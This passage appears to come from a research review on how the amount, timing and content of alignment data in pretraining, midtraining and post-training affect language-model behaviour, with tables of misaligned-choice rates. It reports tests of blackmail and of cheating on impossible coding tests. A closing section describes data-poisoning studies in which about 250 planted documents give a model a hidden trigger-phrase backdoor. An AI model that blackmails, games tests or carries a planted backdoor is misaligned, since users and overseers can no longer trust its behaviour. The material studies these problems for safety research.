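*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model behaves like the AIs described in its training data. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. To two of the models they added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. From another model's data, they filtered out most discussion of AI.

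The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written synthetic documents about 2,671 of these scenarios and kept the rest separate. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
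| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents in the last two rows differed only in content, since their amount, share and timing were the same. The filtered model is evidence that the size of a change to the data is a poor predictor of its effect. Filtering flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data and reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points, while adding documents on aligned AI that made up 1% of the data reduced them by 36. The improvement was about as large on scenarios without matching documents, so the model had not simply memorized the right answers.

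All the models then went through the same post-training, about 4 billion tokens of SFT followed by 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The effect of pretraining survived a substantial amount of later training. But most of the safety examples in post-training were about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking, so they didn't counter what the model had learned from the documents and did little to reinforce it.

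The model that had read about misaligned AI was also better than the unfiltered model after post-training, with or without the system prompt. If the documents had just embedded the behavior they described, that model should have been worse. The researchers suggest that early examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. Sam and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the model that had never seen harmful material was the least safe.

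*Alignment Pretraining* reports that the improvement persisted through benign fine-tuning but did not prevent emergent misalignment. One would expect roughly this difference from Feng and colleagues' linear network, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

### A tenth of the documents, added late

Two other models in the same study received the documents only near the end of base-model training. One received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the run. The other received the same 500 million tokens in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed half and half with ordinary data. Both received about one eleventh as many synthetic tokens as the model that was given them throughout.

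Before post-training, adding the documents late changed the models' choices more than spreading them over the whole run. After post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them in a short extra stage. The 13.2% figure is higher than the 9% above, presumably because the prompting was different. The researchers conclude that developers can get most of the benefit by adding the documents late, without repeating pretraining.

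Eleven times as much data made a difference of two percentage points, which could be chance, since each condition had only one training run. This suggests that extra documents soon stop helping, but the comparison doesn't establish how soon, because the smaller amount also came later, and recency may have made up for the lower volume. Comparing the two late models avoids this problem, since both saw the same 500 million tokens, but the concentration of documents differed, at about 1% of midtraining and 50% of the short extra stage.

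The finding that late data is nearly as good is compatible with Feng and colleagues' result. They trained their models on something new and measured what remained of the earlier training, whereas this study measured how models behaved after post-training that mostly didn't address the documents' subject. Adding the data late could be enough to produce a behavior but leave it easier to remove. Testing this would require fine-tuning the early and late models on the same opposing data.

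### The same documents before reasoning training

OpenAI used documents from the same collection to train a model similar to its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training.

On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*. That order did not hold across seven tests of chat behavior. On five of them, the models trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AI scored about the same. The model trained on the aligned documents did better on a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, and the model trained on the misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well on every chat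 test as the copy trained without these documents. When the models acted as agents, for example by writing code that had to pass impossible tests, their average scores did not differ significantly.

Equal amounts of opposite content thus gave similar results, as they had to some extent after post-training in the smaller models. The OpenAI team suggests that the documents might have made alignment a more prominent concept, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, the amount of text about alignment may matter more than its message. That would support the volume explanation in an odd way, because the model would not be learning the behavior the text describes.

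Later training also had a larger effect than the documents. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, although its rewards did not target alignment. This roughly fits Larsen's hypothesis that a model's alignment will be shaped most by the training that gives it its capabilities, but one pipeline is weak evidence for it.

The difference between this result and the earlier one is hard to attribute to the amount of data, because model size, later training and most of the tests also differed. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents, not far below the 500 million that worked well in the smaller models, but they were probably a far smaller share of all training. Assuming, for illustration, that OpenAI's model saw 10 trillion tokens in pretraining, the documents would come to 0.0034% of them, compared with 0.09% for the late documents in the smaller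 models. Some effect survived on the multiple-choice tests that both teams used. The OpenAI team acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that documents added earlier might have lasted longer.

### A thousandfold range of doses

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of alignment data from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The experiments used an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and control models on unrelated text. After general instruction tuning, they trained every model on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and profit favored the same crew, then tested the models on voyages where the two conflicted.

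A second version replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the two motives conflicted and the dispatcher chose profit. The table shows how often models trained on text about the charter followed it.

| Model | Midtraining tokens | No conflicting examples | With 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 million | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5 million | 39% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19 million | 49% | 9% |
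| Gemma-3-12B | 50 million | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 million | 48% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19 million | 46% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50 million | 62% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 190 million | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% |

The third column shows that, without conflicting examples, models given more midtraining data followed the charter more often. Control versions of these models followed it 18% to 43% of the time. The smallest amount of midtraining data brought no improvement over the controls, while larger amounts raised the rate substantially, up to a ceiling of about 90%. The last column shows that even the larger amounts did little to protect the behavior from conflicting examples. After training on those examples, control models followed the charter 4% to 10% of the time, and most of the midtrained models did no better. Most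 cells come from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little.

The examples were 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them contained at most about 200,000 tokens. In GLM-4.5-Air, they had a stronger effect than midtraining on at least 900 times as many tokens. The content of the data helps explain this. The other 8,028 examples were compatible with both motives, so they didn't penalize a switch to profit, and only the 164 showed the model what to do when the motives conflicted. The midtraining documents had mostly trained the model to predict text about dispatchers, which is a different task from assigning crews.

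In one experiment, midtraining did protect the behavior. GLM-4.5-Air models midtrained on text about profit chose profit 92% of the time, and still chose it 46% of the time after training on 164 examples that favored the charter. The control model chose profit only 9% of the time after the same examples. Baines and colleagues found no other case of such strong resistance. They did not test the 1-billion-token dose with text about profit, so it is unclear whether more midtraining would have protected the behavior further.

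The content of the documents affected the model's behavior even when the amount of data was fixed. About half of the usual charter documents included worked examples of a dispatcher applying the rules. Gemma-3-12B followed the charter 65% of the time after training on 50 million tokens of these documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with an equal amount of general description, the rate was 37%, compared with 22% for the control. This may help explain OpenAI's result, since stories about an AI making good choices are closer to description than to practice at the tasks an agent performs.

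The 164 conflicting examples changed how GLM-4.5-Air acted, but in conversation it still recited the charter's rules and expressed a preference for following them about as often as it did without those examples. If depth means surviving further training, the model's knowledge of the charter was deeply embedded, but its tendency to act on the charter was not.

The fine-tuning method also made a difference. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of SFT on the assignments without conflicts, a midtrained Gemma-4 model that answered without reasoning followed the charter only about 8 percentage points more often than its control. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

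### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in Gemini

Google DeepMind reports that reinforcement learning does not shape much of Gemini's safety behavior, even if it can weaken the effects of earlier training. Its interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only the usual SFT, and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and any other later stages. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on dilemmas about alignment, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a coding task where the model could cheat. Automated graders also found similar rates of unwanted behavior on 50,000 real user prompts.

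The team had not expected this and does not extend the claim to other model families. It credits pretraining and SFT together because the comparison can't separate their effects. The post gives no token or compute figures for any stage, so the result doesn't test whether the amount of training matters. Reinforcement learning may well have used more compute than SFT, in which case a stage's share of post-training compute would be a poor guide to where safety behavior comes from. The rewards also matter. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed a model's conduct considerably with reinforcement learning, but they rewarded good conduct directly.

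The comparison also provides some evidence about depth, because whatever safety behavior SFT produced was still there after reinforcement learning, a long stage of further training. This evidence would be stronger if that stage had consisted only of mathematics and code. Any safety examples in it would have trained the behavior again, and the post doesn't describe what the stage contained. The team did not try to remove the behavior from either version.

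### Absolute count and share

The best evidence on whether absolute amount or share matters comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents were enough to give every model a hidden behavior that appeared only after a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but this roughly twentyfold difference in share had little effect.

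Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden an effect of the planted documents' share of the training data. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smallest model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data, and the number of planted documents still mattered more than their share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds the qualification that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on how far training has progressed as well as on the model's size.

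This result counts against the share version of the volume explanation, at least for how a model acquires a behavior. If 0.00016% of the training data is sometimes enough to instill a behavior, the usual argument that safety training is too small a fraction of the total to matter can't be right in general. But a trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the rest of the training data neither reinforced nor opposed the model's response to it. Refusal differs because it competes with the helpful answers in ordinary instruction data. Share could still matter for behaviors that conflict with the rest of the data, which Souly and colleagues' main experiments did not test.

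Even if learning a behavior takes a constant number of documents, keeping it may not. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues took three versions of one model that had learned a planted behavior almost perfectly and continued training them on clean data. The behavior faded at different rates, depending on how they had spread the planted documents through the earlier training. One version lost the behavior faster than another at first but retained more of it after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, they draw no conclusion about the cause.
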